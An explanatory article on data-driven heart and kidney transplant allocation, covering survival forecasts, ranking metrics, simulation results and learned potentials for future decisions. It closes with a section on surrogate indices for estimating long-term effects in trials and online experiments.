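Both forecasts are medians rather than averages, because an average depends on the longest survival times, which are hard to estimate. Using medians is common practice, but it doesn't quite fit the goal of maximising total life-years. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying during surgery and will otherwise live 15 years. The median survival is 15 years, but the average is 9. A policy with this goal should use 9, because the total for many such patients would be about 9 years multiplied by the number of patients.

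Anagnostides and colleagues also mention that a policy could give critically ill patients more priority by multiplying waiting-list survival by a factor of 1 or more before subtracting it. Like β in kidney exchange, this factor is a value judgement.

### What the simulator found

When a donor heart arrives in the simulation, the policy ranks the compatible patients. The acceptance model gives the probability that the top-ranked patient's hospital will accept the heart, and if the hospital refuses, the next patient gets the offer. Patients join the list, die, or change in condition as they did in the records. If the simulated policy leaves a patient waiting who actually received a heart, there is no record of what would have happened next, so the simulator keeps that patient stable. This may make policies that leave very sick patients waiting look better than they are.

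Anagnostides and colleagues compared the greedy policy with the current US policy, which ranks patients within each tier by waiting time, longest first. In this comparison, the greedy policy gives a heart to nobody if no patient would gain. They also tried two small changes to the current policy: ordering patients within a tier by forecast gain, and refusing any transplant with a negative forecast gain. The table shows average life-years gained over 10 simulations of each month in early 2019.

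| Policy | January | February | March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 932 | 1,081 | 1,039 | 3,052 |
| Current, ordered by gain within tiers | 952 | 1,257 | 1,149 | 3,358 |
| Current, without negative gains | 1,151 | 1,289 | 1,380 | 3,820 |
| Current, with both changes | 1,236 | 1,523 | 1,588 | 4,347 |
| Greedy | 1,317 | 1,638 | 1,644 | 4,599 |

The greedy policy gains 51% more life-years than the current one. The two small changes together achieve 84% of that improvement, so the transplant network could keep its tiers and still get most of the benefit. Refusing transplants with a negative forecast gain helps the most, because the current policy makes many of them. Anagnostides and colleagues add that the current policy emphasizes preventing deaths on the waiting list more, which partly explains its low score.

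However, the simulator measures life-years gained with the same forecasts that the greedy policy maximises. If a forecast is too high for one patient, the greedy policy is more likely to choose that patient, and the simulator then counts the error as a benefit. Suppose 50 patients would each gain exactly 8 years from a heart, and the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 years. The highest of the 50 forecasts will be about 12.5 years on average. The greedy policy would appear to gain 12.5 years per heart when it really gains 8, the same as choosing at random. The current policy doesn't use the forecasts, so these errors don't inflate its result. The effect could be large because the survival model ranks only about 60% of pairs correctly, so the 51% is best read as what the greedy policy would achieve if the forecasts were right.

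The forecasts may also be less accurate for decisions that were rare in the past. In the simulations, raising the maximum distance between donor and hospital from 500 to 1,000 nautical miles increased life-years gained by roughly 20%, and raising it again to 2,000 added about 8%. But US policy has long favoured nearby patients, so most of the recorded transplants involved fairly short distances. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that the survival model may be less reliable for long distances.

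They also found that life-years gained would rise by about 23% if hospitals had to accept every heart. They suspect that hospitals refuse hearts partly because regulators' evaluations may reward good results more than a large number of transplants. Surgeons may also refuse a heart because they know something about it that isn't in the data, and in that case forcing them to accept it would do harm that the simulator can't detect.

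### Accurate on average, wrong at the top

The C-index weights every pair of patients equally, but when only one heart is available, the choice depends only on which patient is ranked first. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example with 100 patients, in which patient 1 would survive for 1 unit of time after a transplant, patient 2 for 2 units, and so on. A model ranks patients 2 to 100 perfectly but puts patient 1 at the top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its C-index is 0.98, far higher than that of any real model of heart transplants, but a policy that follows it gives the heart to the patient who would benefit least.

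They then prove two general results. However close to 1 the C-index is, a policy that picks one patient from the model's ranking can achieve almost none of the possible benefit. No policy, even a randomized one, can use a high C-index to guarantee a better result than picking a patient at random.

The second result is less alarming than it sounds, because its proof uses a case where one patient would do badly and all the others would do about equally well, so a random choice is nearly as good as the best one. The proofs also use patient outcomes picked to make the policy look as bad as possible. They show that a good C-index doesn't guarantee good allocation, but they don't show that existing systems allocate organs badly.

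Zilberstein and colleagues propose a measure that people normally use to evaluate search engines, where the top results matter most. Let Tᵢ be the true survival of the patient whom the model ranks in position i. The discounted cumulative gain of the top k patients is

DCG@k = T₁/log₂(2) + T₂/log₂(3) + … + Tₖ/log₂(k + 1)

Dividing DCG@k by its value for a perfect ranking gives the normalised version, NDCG@k. When k is 1, this is the survival of the model's top-ranked patient divided by the survival of the best patient, or 0.01 in the example. A policy that always picks the top-ranked patient from a model with an NDCG@1 of 0.8 therefore gets 80% of the best possible survival. For larger k, the guarantee is weaker. With k = 5, a policy that picks randomly among the top five, with better odds for higher positions, is guaranteed only about a third of that share on average.

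### Fitting a model to the choice

Decision-focused learning means fitting a model so that it leads to good decisions, even if some of its other predictions get worse. Zilberstein and colleagues do this in two stages. They first fit an ordinary survival model, such as Cox regression, and use it to fill in the censored records. If a heart was still working six years after surgery, its filled-in survival is six years plus the additional time the model expects, up to a total of 20 years.

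They then train a set of decision trees on the completed records, using a penalty with two parts. One part, with 30% of the weight, is the squared error in the predicted years. The other part penalizes pairs of patients ranked in the wrong order, or in the right order but with predictions less than one year apart. They multiply each pair's penalty by how much NDCG would change if the two patients swapped places, so a mistake about who comes first adds much more to the penalty than a mistake between two patients in the middle of the ranking. The squared error keeps the forecasts from drifting too far from the actual years.

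To test the method, they took only the transplants with a known date of failure and hid some of those dates, so that they could compare the rankings with the truth:

| Model used in the first stage | NDCG@1 before | NDCG@1 after | C-index before | C-index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.230 | 0.437 | 0.500 | 0.636 |
| Cox regression | 0.288 | 0.494 | 0.623 | 0.637 |
| Accelerated failure time | 0.264 | 0.401 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
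| DeepSurv | 0.272 | 0.406 | 0.626 | 0.637 |
| DeepHit | 0.216 | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.637 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate ignores the features and gives every patient the same forecast, so its top patient is effectively arbitrary. The other four models use the features and have a much better C-index, but their top patients did little better than that arbitrary one, and DeepHit's did slightly worse. This result is stronger evidence for the argument than the proofs, because it comes from real patients and standard models. After the second stage, NDCG@1 rose by 49% to 108%, and the C-index improved slightly.

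The size of the improvement is uncertain because NDCG@1 depends on a single patient in each test. The standard deviation of NDCG@1 across tests was around 0.2 before the second stage and 0.25 after. Measures that cover more patients vary less and show smaller improvements. For Cox regression, NDCG@10 rose from 0.360 to 0.425, and NDCG@100 only from 0.424 to 0.442.

About half the survival times in the full registry of 60,055 transplants are censored, so the true ranking is unknown. Zilberstein and colleagues estimated NDCG in two ways. The first fills in the missing survival times with a survival model, and by this measure NDCG@1 rose by 12% to 37%. This estimate is partly circular because the method's training data were filled in similarly, although the researchers fitted the evaluation models separately. The second uses only hearts with a known survival time and gives more weight to those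 that were likely to have been censored. For example, a heart with a one in four chance of remaining under observation until it failed counts four times. By this measure the improvements were larger, but so erratic that one patient could dominate the result, and two of the five were not statistically significant.

Zilberstein and colleagues also say that the improvement would add nearly 50,000 life-years a year in the United States. They get this figure by multiplying 4,000 annual transplants by a median graft survival of 12 years, on the basis that their method roughly doubles NDCG@1. But doubling the survival of every heart would mean a typical survival of 24 years, which is longer than the 20-year limit on the model's forecasts. The number of patients in whom a heart would last that long is also limited, and each of them needs only one. A simulation of the whole waiting list would give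 a more realistic figure. The test also ranks past transplants, each with its own donor, whereas an actual policy ranks the patients waiting for one particular heart.

Another problem is that the method predicts graft survival rather than life-years gained. The difference may matter even for hearts, although Zilberstein and colleagues argue that it matters little there because patients on the waiting list usually don't live long without a transplant. In the heart simulator, transplants with a negative forecast gain were common under the current policy, and refusing them increased the total by 25%. Such transplants would be rare if survival without a transplant were almost always short. A computer could apply the same ranking penalty to the difference between forecast survival with and without a transplant. But no record contains both survival times for the same patient, so researchers couldn't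 test that ranking by hiding known results and checking against them, as they did for graft survival.

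## Counting the effect of a decision on later decisions

The greedy policy could fall short of the largest possible total even if every forecast were right, because giving a heart to one patient today changes who is waiting for the next heart. Zilberstein and colleagues illustrate this with two patients and two hearts.

### Two patients and two hearts

Patient 1 has blood type AB and can take a heart from a donor of any type. Patient 2 has type O and can take only a type O heart. A type O heart arrives first and a type A heart arrives later. These gains, in life-years, reproduce the totals in the example:

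| | Type O heart (arrives first) | Type A heart (arrives second) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (AB) | 10 | 10 |
| Patient 2 (O) | 9 | Incompatible |

The greedy policy gives the first heart to Patient 1, because 10 is more than 9. The second heart then goes unused, and the total is 10. If Patient 2 gets the first heart instead, Patient 1 can have the second, and the total is 19. This plan would be better even if Patient 2 gained only a few weeks.

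The mistake arises because life-years gained compares getting a transplant with never getting one. Without this heart, Patient 2 would never get a transplant, but Patient 1 would get another heart a little later, so the first heart adds no life-years for Patient 1.

Zilberstein and colleagues correct for this with an adjusted score:

Q = U − P

U is the immediate utility, here the life-years gained from the transplant. P is the potential, an estimate of what the patient would be worth to later decisions if left waiting. The policy gives the heart to the patient with the highest adjusted score Q. If the potentials are 10 for Patient 1 and 0 for Patient 2, their adjusted scores are 0 and 9, and Patient 2 gets the heart.

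In practice, nobody knows in advance whether a type A heart will come. Suppose one will reach Patient 1 in time with probability q, and Patient 2 will never have another chance. Patient 1's potential is then 10q, and Patient 2 should get the heart if 9 is greater than 10 − 10q, that is, if q is above 10%. The potential therefore depends on which donors are likely to arrive as well as on how long patients live.

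Let V(L) be the expected total that the best policy would achieve from now on with waiting list L. Giving the heart to patient p achieves U now and V(L without p) later. The exact potential of p is therefore V(L) − V(L without p), the amount by which the future total falls when p leaves the list. Nobody can calculate V for a real waiting list because there are far too many possible lists, so researchers estimate potentials from a few facts, such as blood type.

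### When the best reward differs from the goal

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a general version of this problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish the designer's measure of success from the reward that a program learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find, within some set of possible rewards, the one that leads to the most success when the program pursues it:

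R* = the R that maximises E[G(h)], where h is the history produced by a program that pursues R

G is the designer's measure of success. In one experiment, G is higher the less time a simulated animal spends hungry. The animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The best rewards found also favoured not being thirsty, although G takes no account of thirst. A program with unlimited time to learn and plan would discover on its own that drinking makes eating possible, but a more limited program does better with a reward for drinking.

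Jonathan Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), develops this explanation. The goal is the best reward for a program that can plan perfectly, but a different reward may serve the goal better when the program can't. The best available reward is never worse than the goal, provided the goal is one of the options. The greedy heart policy is an extreme case of a limited program because it doesn't look ahead at all.

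Changing a reward can also go badly wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, recall a simulated bicycle that received a reward for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in circles. They show that a designer can avoid such results by adding only bonuses of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before an action, s′ is the situation after it, Φ gives a value to each situation, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Without discounting, the bonuses along any route add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, because everything in between cancels. Riding in a circle earns nothing. If Φ has the same value at the end of every run, the bonuses add the same amount to every policy's total and can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus of another form will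 change the best policy in some environment.

The exact potential P for a heart patient fits this formula. If Φ is V and there is no discounting, removing patient p from the list changes Φ by V(L without p) − V(L), which is −P, so subtracting the potential is the same as adding one of these bonuses. The bonus makes no difference to a policy that already plans ahead perfectly, but it can change every choice of a greedy policy, and with the exact V it makes the greedy policy optimal. An approximate potential can make a greedy policy worse.

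### Prices from past allocations

Once a period is over, its records list every donor who arrived and every patient who was waiting. A computer can use them to find the allocation that would have been best. In Zilberstein and colleagues' version, x(d,p) is 1 if patient p gets the heart of donor d, and 0 otherwise. The problem covers only compatible pairs:

maximise Σ U(d,p) · x(d,p)

subject to:
- Σ x(d,p) over all patients p is at most 1, for each donor d
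- Σ x(d,p) over all donors d is at most 1, for each patient p
- every x(d,p) is 0 or 1

A month of US heart transplants has tens to hundreds of thousands of these variables. A standard program solves the problem in seconds, although problems with so many yes-or-no choices are often very hard. This one is easier because its structure lets the program allow fractional values for the variables and still find a best solution in whole numbers.

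The solution also gives a dual value for each limit, which measures how much the total would rise if the limit were slightly looser. In the example, the total would rise from 19 to 20 if Patient 1 could have two hearts, and fall by 10 without Patient 1. When Patient 2's dual value is 0, any value from 1 to 10 for Patient 1 is consistent with the best solution. Subtracting a value above 1 from Patient 1's gain puts Patient 2 first, so the dual value can be used as a potential.

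*Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation* (Farias, Trichakis and Bertsimas, 2013) uses such prices to design a points system for kidneys from deceased donors. Policymakers choose the criteria for awarding points, such as waiting time, and any fairness constraints, such as a minimum share of transplants for some group. A computer then solves the matching problem on historical data under those constraints and uses the resulting prices to adjust the value of each possible transplant. Linear regression then sets the points for each criterion so that patients' scores are as close as possible to the adjusted values.

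When experts use β in kidney exchange, they set the extra weight first and then see how many hard-to-match patients get a transplant. The 2013 method instead has them choose the minimum share and uses the data to calculate the extra weight needed to reach it.

In one case study, Farias and colleagues used the same criteria and fairness constraints as a system that US policymakers had recently proposed. Their points produced an 8% larger gain in life-years. Relaxing some of the fairness constraints raised the gain by as much as 30%. The 8% figure is more useful for judging the method because that comparison keeps all of the policymakers' fairness constraints.

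A weakness of the last step is that ordinary regression minimizes error across all possible transplants, including the many that no sensible policy would choose. As with survival forecasts, scores can be close to the right values on average and still rank the wrong patient first.

### Searching by simulation

In kidney exchange, living donors wait in the pool with their patients, so each swap uses up donors as well as patients. *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2012) proposed potentials for this setting. At each step, the exchange runs its ordinary matching program but subtracts the potentials of whatever the match would use up. The paper gives a theoretical comparison of potentials attached to single pairs, possible transplants, cycles of swaps and the entire pool. Assigning a potential to every possible pool could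 reproduce the best policy, but there are far too many possible pools to learn a potential for each.

*FutureMatch* learns 20 potentials, one for each of the 16 combinations of patient and donor blood types and one for each of the 4 blood types of altruistic donors, who give a kidney without needing one in return. An altruistic type O donor should have a high potential, because the donor's kidney suits patients of every blood type and could start a long chain of transplants. A pair that needs a type O kidney should have a low potential, because it is hard to match and unlikely to make many other transplants possible.

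The framework multiplies the weight of each possible transplant by 1 − P₁ − P₂, where P₁ and P₂ are the potentials of the two participants it connects. If these are 0.2 and 0.1, the transplant keeps 70% of its weight. It can still go ahead, but the program will choose it less often when the alternatives use up less valuable donors.

*FutureMatch* finds the 20 potentials with a search program called SMAC. SMAC proposes a set of potentials, runs a simulation with them, and records how well the exchange did on the experts' chosen goal. It then uses the results so far to build a statistical model of which potentials tend to do well, and uses that model to choose the next set. This search tries to solve the optimal reward problem directly, with the exchange's short-sighted matching program as the limited program.

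Dickerson and Sandholm tested the framework on pools drawn at random from real exchange data, with 24 weekly rounds of matching and 140 pools for each setting. In pools of 500, *FutureMatch* made a median of three more matches than ordinary matching, a small but statistically significant gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of potentials, because *FutureMatch* also allowed for planned transplants that fall through and ordinary matching did not. Allowing for these failures can matter a great deal, because a three-way swap in which each transplant has a 70% chance of going ahead has only a 34% chance of succeeding as a whole. The tests also suggested that the exchange needs the extra weight β to avoid favouring patients who are easy to match.

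Anagnostides and colleagues applied the same search to hearts, with one potential for each of the four patient blood types. After 50 rounds of search on data from January to March 2019, the potentials raised total life-years by an average of 31 a month, or 1.6%, over the following nine months, although the November total was lower with potentials than without.

Search optimises the goal itself, but every set of potentials requires a new simulation, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with the number of features. When Zilberstein and colleagues added nine geographical regions to the four blood types, the potentials that SMAC found gained 12 fewer life-years a month. The search could have set the nine new numbers to zero and lost nothing, so it either failed to find good values or fitted quirks of the training data.

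### Imitating a planner with hindsight

Zilberstein and colleagues use imitation instead of the search. They solve the matching problem above for a past period, which shows whom a planner with full knowledge of that period would have chosen for each heart. They then adjust the potentials so that the greedy policy, using Q, makes the same choices as often as possible.

If p* is the planner's choice for a heart, training tries to make Q(p*) higher than the Q of every other compatible patient. One way to measure failure is the listwise loss:

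loss = −log[exp(Q(p*)) / Σ exp(Q(p))]

The sum covers all compatible patients, including p*. The fraction is close to 1 when the planner's choice has by far the highest score. In the example with two hearts, the planner chooses Patient 2. With no potentials, Patient 1 scores 10 and Patient 2 scores 9, so the fraction is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A potential of 3 for Patient 1 lowers that patient's score to 7, which raises the fraction to 0.88 and cuts the loss to 0.13. The computer adds up the losses for all the hearts and adjusts the potentials to reduce the total. This takes minutes, which is orders of magnitude faster than search.

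Because training is so fast, the potentials can depend on many more facts. The largest version is a neural network with 34 inputs, including both blood types, the patient's region, the forecast gain, and the mix of blood types and regions on the waiting list. A patient's potential can therefore change as the list changes. For example, a patient with type AB may be worth keeping on the list only at some times.

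Three months of records contain only one sequence of events, which a flexible model could memorise. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore made new sequences by drawing donors and patients from the records at random and changing when they arrive. Each patient's illness still runs its recorded course from the new starting date. This added between 10 and 41 life-years a month for the 34-input network, depending on the loss, and about 4 for most of the simpler potentials.

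Training a policy to copy a planner who knows the future can teach it choices that are worse on average. Suppose a type O heart would give Patient 1 ten years and Patient 2 only two, and a type A heart, which only Patient 1 can use, follows 60% of the time. When it does, the planner gives the first heart to Patient 2 and the second to Patient 1, for a total of 12 life-years instead of 10. Otherwise, the planner gives the first heart to Patient 1, for 10 instead of 2. Training on these choices will rank Patient 2 first, because the planner chooses Patient 2 more often. But always choosing Patient 2 averages 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 life-years, while always choosing Patient 1 gives 10. Giving more weight in training to decisions where more is at stake would correct this, and Zilberstein and colleagues mention the option of weighting decisions by their value. Search by simulation avoids the problem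 because it scores a policy on total life-years.

The policy also doesn't learn from imitation to turn down a poor heart so that a patient can wait for a better one. The training data leave out hearts that the planner discarded, and adding the same amount to every patient's potential leaves the loss unchanged. So the fitted potentials can be used to rank patients, but not to decide whether anyone should take the heart. In the tests, the policy discards a heart only if the patient it ranks first would gain nothing from it.

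The planner's choices are calculated, so the potentials don't copy what surgeons or the transplant network decided. They still depend indirectly on past practice, because the patients on the list in early 2019 were the ones whom earlier policy had left waiting. A new policy would gradually change that list. The potentials may then no longer suit it, and the network would need to refit them.

### How much the potentials add

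Zilberstein and colleagues trained on January to March 2019 and tested on the actual sequence of donors and patients from April to December. They also used imitation to fit the weights of a linear score of the kind the US transplant network is considering for hearts. That score uses features such as medical urgency, waiting time and sensitization, but not the forecast gain.

| Policy | Mean life-years gained per month | Share of hindsight optimum |
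|---|---|---|
| Current US policy | 1,422 | 40.9% |
| Optimised linear score | 2,354 | 67.7% |
| Greedy | 3,280 | 94.4% |
| Blood-type potentials, fitted by search | 3,292 | 94.7% |
| Blood-type potentials, neural network | 3,298 | 94.9% |
| Potentials with 34 inputs, neural network | 3,302 | 95.0% |
| Hindsight optimum | 3,475 | 100% |

Almost all of the improvement comes from using forecast benefit. The policy with the best potentials gains 1,880 more life-years a month than the current policy, and the greedy policy, which uses forecast benefit without potentials, achieves 1,858 (99%) of that gain. The greedy policy already reaches 94.4% of the optimum, compared with the 95% that Zilberstein and colleagues emphasise for their best policy. Potentials therefore close about 11% of the remaining gap. Nobody knows how much of the rest a policy could close without knowing the future.

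The extra 22 life-years a month are still worth having. They add up to 264 a year, about as many as 26 more transplants would provide if each added ten years, and they require no extra donors. The improvement over the greedy policy is statistically significant, but the difference between the two neural networks isn't, so there is little reason to prefer a potential with 34 inputs to one that depends only on blood type and is much easier to explain to patients.

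Potentials matter less in these tests than in the two-patient example, probably because real waiting lists are long. With only two patients, giving a heart to the wrong one can waste the next heart, but a list of hundreds will usually include somebody who would gain almost as much from it.

Fitting the linear score well mattered far more. Search found weights that gained only 1,688 life-years a month, 666 fewer than the 2,354 gained with the weights from imitation. The network had published no weights for hearts by early 2026, so 2,354 is the gain the researchers could get using its preliminary list of features, not a forecast for the policy it will adopt. A committee would also choose weights with other goals in mind.

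A policy can also take the next donor into account by waiting for one. Doctors can keep some brain-dead donors stable for a day or two, so Anagnostides and colleagues simulated a policy that collects several of these hearts before allocating them together. Groups of up to five, with a limit of 48 hours, added 39, 20 and 57 life-years in January, February and March 2019. This benefit is similar to the one they found from potentials, and waiting requires no learning. Groups of two made the February result slightly worse.

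### The forecasts that grade the policies

As in the earlier heart simulation, the greedy policy relies on the same forecasts that are used to measure the results, so forecasting errors inflate its total more than the totals of the current policy and the linear score. The hindsight optimum has the same problem. It is calculated with advance knowledge of which donors will arrive and how patients' conditions will change while they wait, but it still relies on forecasts of how long patients will live after a transplant.

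Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are imperfect and that unrecorded differences between patients may distort them. They reply that their method works with any forecasts, so better ones can replace these. This defends the method well, but it doesn't show that the greedy policy would really gain 1,858 more life-years a month. A fairer test would choose patients with one survival model and grade the results with another, fitted to different patients. The comparison between greedy and potentials is more reliable, because both use the same forecasts to choose patients.

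The totals also vary widely between simulators. Anagnostides and colleagues tested a greedy policy on the same nine months, with the same distance limit and every offer accepted, and it gained an average of 1,954 life-years a month, compared with 3,280 in the later study. One likely reason is that they forecast median survival, while the later study describes its forecasts as expected survival. The order of the policies is more reliable than the differences in life-years between them.

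### If hospitals can refuse

The tests of potentials assume that hospitals accept every heart they are offered, although in practice they decline most offers. When Anagnostides and colleagues included refusals in their simulation, the greedy policy gained 51% more than the current one. In the later study, which left out refusals, it gained 131% more. Refusals may explain only part of this difference, because the two studies cover different months and use different distance limits. Another part may come from the later study's rules, under which only the current policy goes ahead with transplants that have a negative forecast gain. Some hospitals might have refused those hearts.

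Zilberstein and colleagues suggest handling refusals by treating U as an expected value, multiplying each gain by the probability that the hospital accepts. This is right if there is time for only one offer. Suppose one patient would gain 12 years but has a 20% chance of acceptance, and another would gain 9 with an 80% chance. The expected values are 2.4 and 7.2, so the second patient comes first. If there is time for both offers, starting with the first patient is better, because it gives 2.4 + 0.8 × 7.2 = 8.2 years on average, compared with 7.2 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 7.7 in the reverse order. The best order therefore depends on how many offers can be made while the heart is still usable, which the expected value of each offer doesn't account for.

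### Differences between blood types

Under every policy in the study, type AB patients had the highest transplant rates, and type O patients had the lowest, along with the highest risk of dying on the waiting list. This happened even though the motivating example for potentials is a type O patient who loses a heart to someone who could have taken another. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because type O patients are the largest group and can take hearts only from type O donors. The gap was especially wide under the optimised linear score, which greatly reduced deaths among type AB patients, while types A and B had higher death rates.

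Potentials made transplant rates more even among types A, B and AB, but type O patients still had a lower rate. This is consistent with the goal of increasing total life-years, in which a year counts the same for every blood type. Potentials save a type O heart for a type O patient only when that raises the total.

Zilberstein and colleagues reply that life-years gained is only one possible goal, and that their method can serve others. Experts could give more weight to disadvantaged patients, or put fairness constraints on the hindsight planner so that the method learns potentials that imitate a fairer allocation. The policy based on the heart survey, which also learned from a hindsight planner, is some evidence that changing the goal works. Compared with the greedy policy, it gave more transplants to biologically disadvantaged patients, including those with type O blood, with little loss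 of life-years.

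## Weighting early signals of a distant outcome

Heart researchers can fit their models to decades of survival records, but a video site that changes its ranking software today has no such record for the new version. If the site wants users to be satisfied a year from now, it would have to wait a year to learn whether the change helped, and few companies wait that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. It is based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities.

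Companies instead rely on surrogates, which are early measurements used in place of an outcome that takes a long time to arrive. Cancer researchers use tumour size as a surrogate for survival, and a video site might use the hours people watch in their first week. There are usually several possible surrogates, and they can conflict, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one.

### The surrogate index

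Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, let data make that decision. Their surrogate index is the late outcome that one would predict from a person's early measurements:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is the set of facts about the person before the treatment, such as age. Researchers fit the index on older records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. They then calculate it for everyone in a new experiment, which has the early measurements but not the late outcome. The estimated effect of the treatment is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group.

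If the index is linear, the forecast effect is a weighted sum of the effects on the early signals. Suppose a school district tests smaller classes and wants to know the effect on graduation. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.6 points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the forecast effect on graduation is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 percentage points.

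The forecast is right under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and control groups in the experiment were alike beforehand, as they are on average when assignment is random.
- Surrogacy: the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. Formally, once S and X are known, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help to predict Y.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same expected outcome in the older records and in the experiment.

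Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Smaller classes might help children in ways that test scores miss, such as by improving their social skills. Adding surrogates can capture more of these effects, but it may not be enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the whole effect passes through the early measurements, because an unrecorded factor may influence both those measurements and the late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index for that situation.

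Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a job programme for welfare recipients in California. A trial in Riverside county had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed both groups for nine years. Over those 36 quarters, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid the later results, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, and checked how early the index would have correctly estimated the programme's nine-year effect.

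| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Forecast from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so extending the early results would have given almost twice the true benefit. The index was close after six quarters because it drew on older records to estimate how well early work and earnings predict employment years later.

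However, the first row's forecast of 1.1 points has a standard error of only 0.3, so the true effect is more than 17 standard errors away. The standard error measures only sampling variation and would be just as small if surrogacy were badly wrong. Athey and colleagues could check surrogacy because they had the full nine years of data. They found that with three or fewer quarters of early data, programme participation still helped a great deal to predict employment. A researcher who needs the index can't run this check because they don't have the late outcome.

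They therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier trials. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared surrogate forecasts with the actual results of nine long-running trials in development economics. The forecasts tended to be too low, as one would expect if some of the benefit did not pass through the surrogates. The same seems to have happened in GAIN's first quarters.

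An index can be good enough to choose a policy even if its forecasts are imperfect. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the late outcome was a company's revenue over 18 months. A policy fitted to the surrogate index outperformed the status quo, while one fitted directly to revenue from the first one to six months showed no detectable improvement. Policies fitted to the index and to the actual 18-month revenue performed similarly, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

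### Better signs and worse outcomes

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s, is the standard example of a surrogate that failed. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST first checked that the drugs suppressed these patients' extra beats, then randomly gave them either a drug or a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised mortality.

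Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. An index fitted to heart patients' records would have given extra heartbeats a negative weight and predicted that the drugs would save lives. More records would have made that weight more precise without correcting the prediction, because the drugs did harm in some way that a count of extra heartbeats doesn't measure. Adding other surrogates would have helped only if they captured that harm.

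The same thing can happen with advertising. Athey and colleagues describe a company that runs informative adverts and learns that clicks go with purchases. If it then uses clicks to judge a clickbait advert, it will overestimate the sales. Time spent on the seller's website would be a useful second surrogate, because people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

Reversals of this kind seem uncommon online, and most workshop participants did not see them as a widespread problem. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But two months is not very long, and companies tend to stop experiments early when the results look bad, so the long-term data include few of those experiments.

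The known reversals also come mostly from changes to the quality of what people see. Facebook switched off some of its penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Recommender weights control this kind of change, so a computer that searches for the weights with the best early results is more likely to run into a reversal than an engineer who tests a new button.

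Optimising a surrogate can also destroy its value. One participant gave the example of a site that finds activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer mean people have formed a habit.

### Correlations between people and effects of changes

The weights in the GAIN study's index come from comparing different people. Those who worked more early on also worked more later. Weights can also come from past experiments, by comparing each change's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the late outcome. The two methods can give weights with opposite signs.

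In an invented example, half of a video site's users are busy and half have a lot of free time. The site starts to recommend more clickbait.

| | Hours watched in first week | Still subscribed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Busy users, before | 2 | 40% |
| Users with free time, before | 10 | 80% |
| Busy users, after | 3 | 38% |
| Users with free time, after | 11 | 78% |

Before the change, users who watched 8 more hours were 40 percentage points more likely to stay, so a weight fitted to the differences between users is +5 points per hour of watching. But the change added an hour for everybody and lowered subscriptions by 2 points, so a weight fitted to experiments like this one is −2. An analyst who refitted the first weight every month would see nothing wrong, because it is still +5 after the change. Free time is a confounder, since it leads people both to watch more and to keep their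 subscriptions.

This happens with real data too. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment in which the internet radio company Pandora varied the number of adverts. Compared with the experiment's results, estimates from ordinary user records were often biased, and some had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls for differences between listeners. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that weights from experiments are preferable when a company has enough experiments, although two companies reported that weights from user records usually led to the same decisions as the long-term results.

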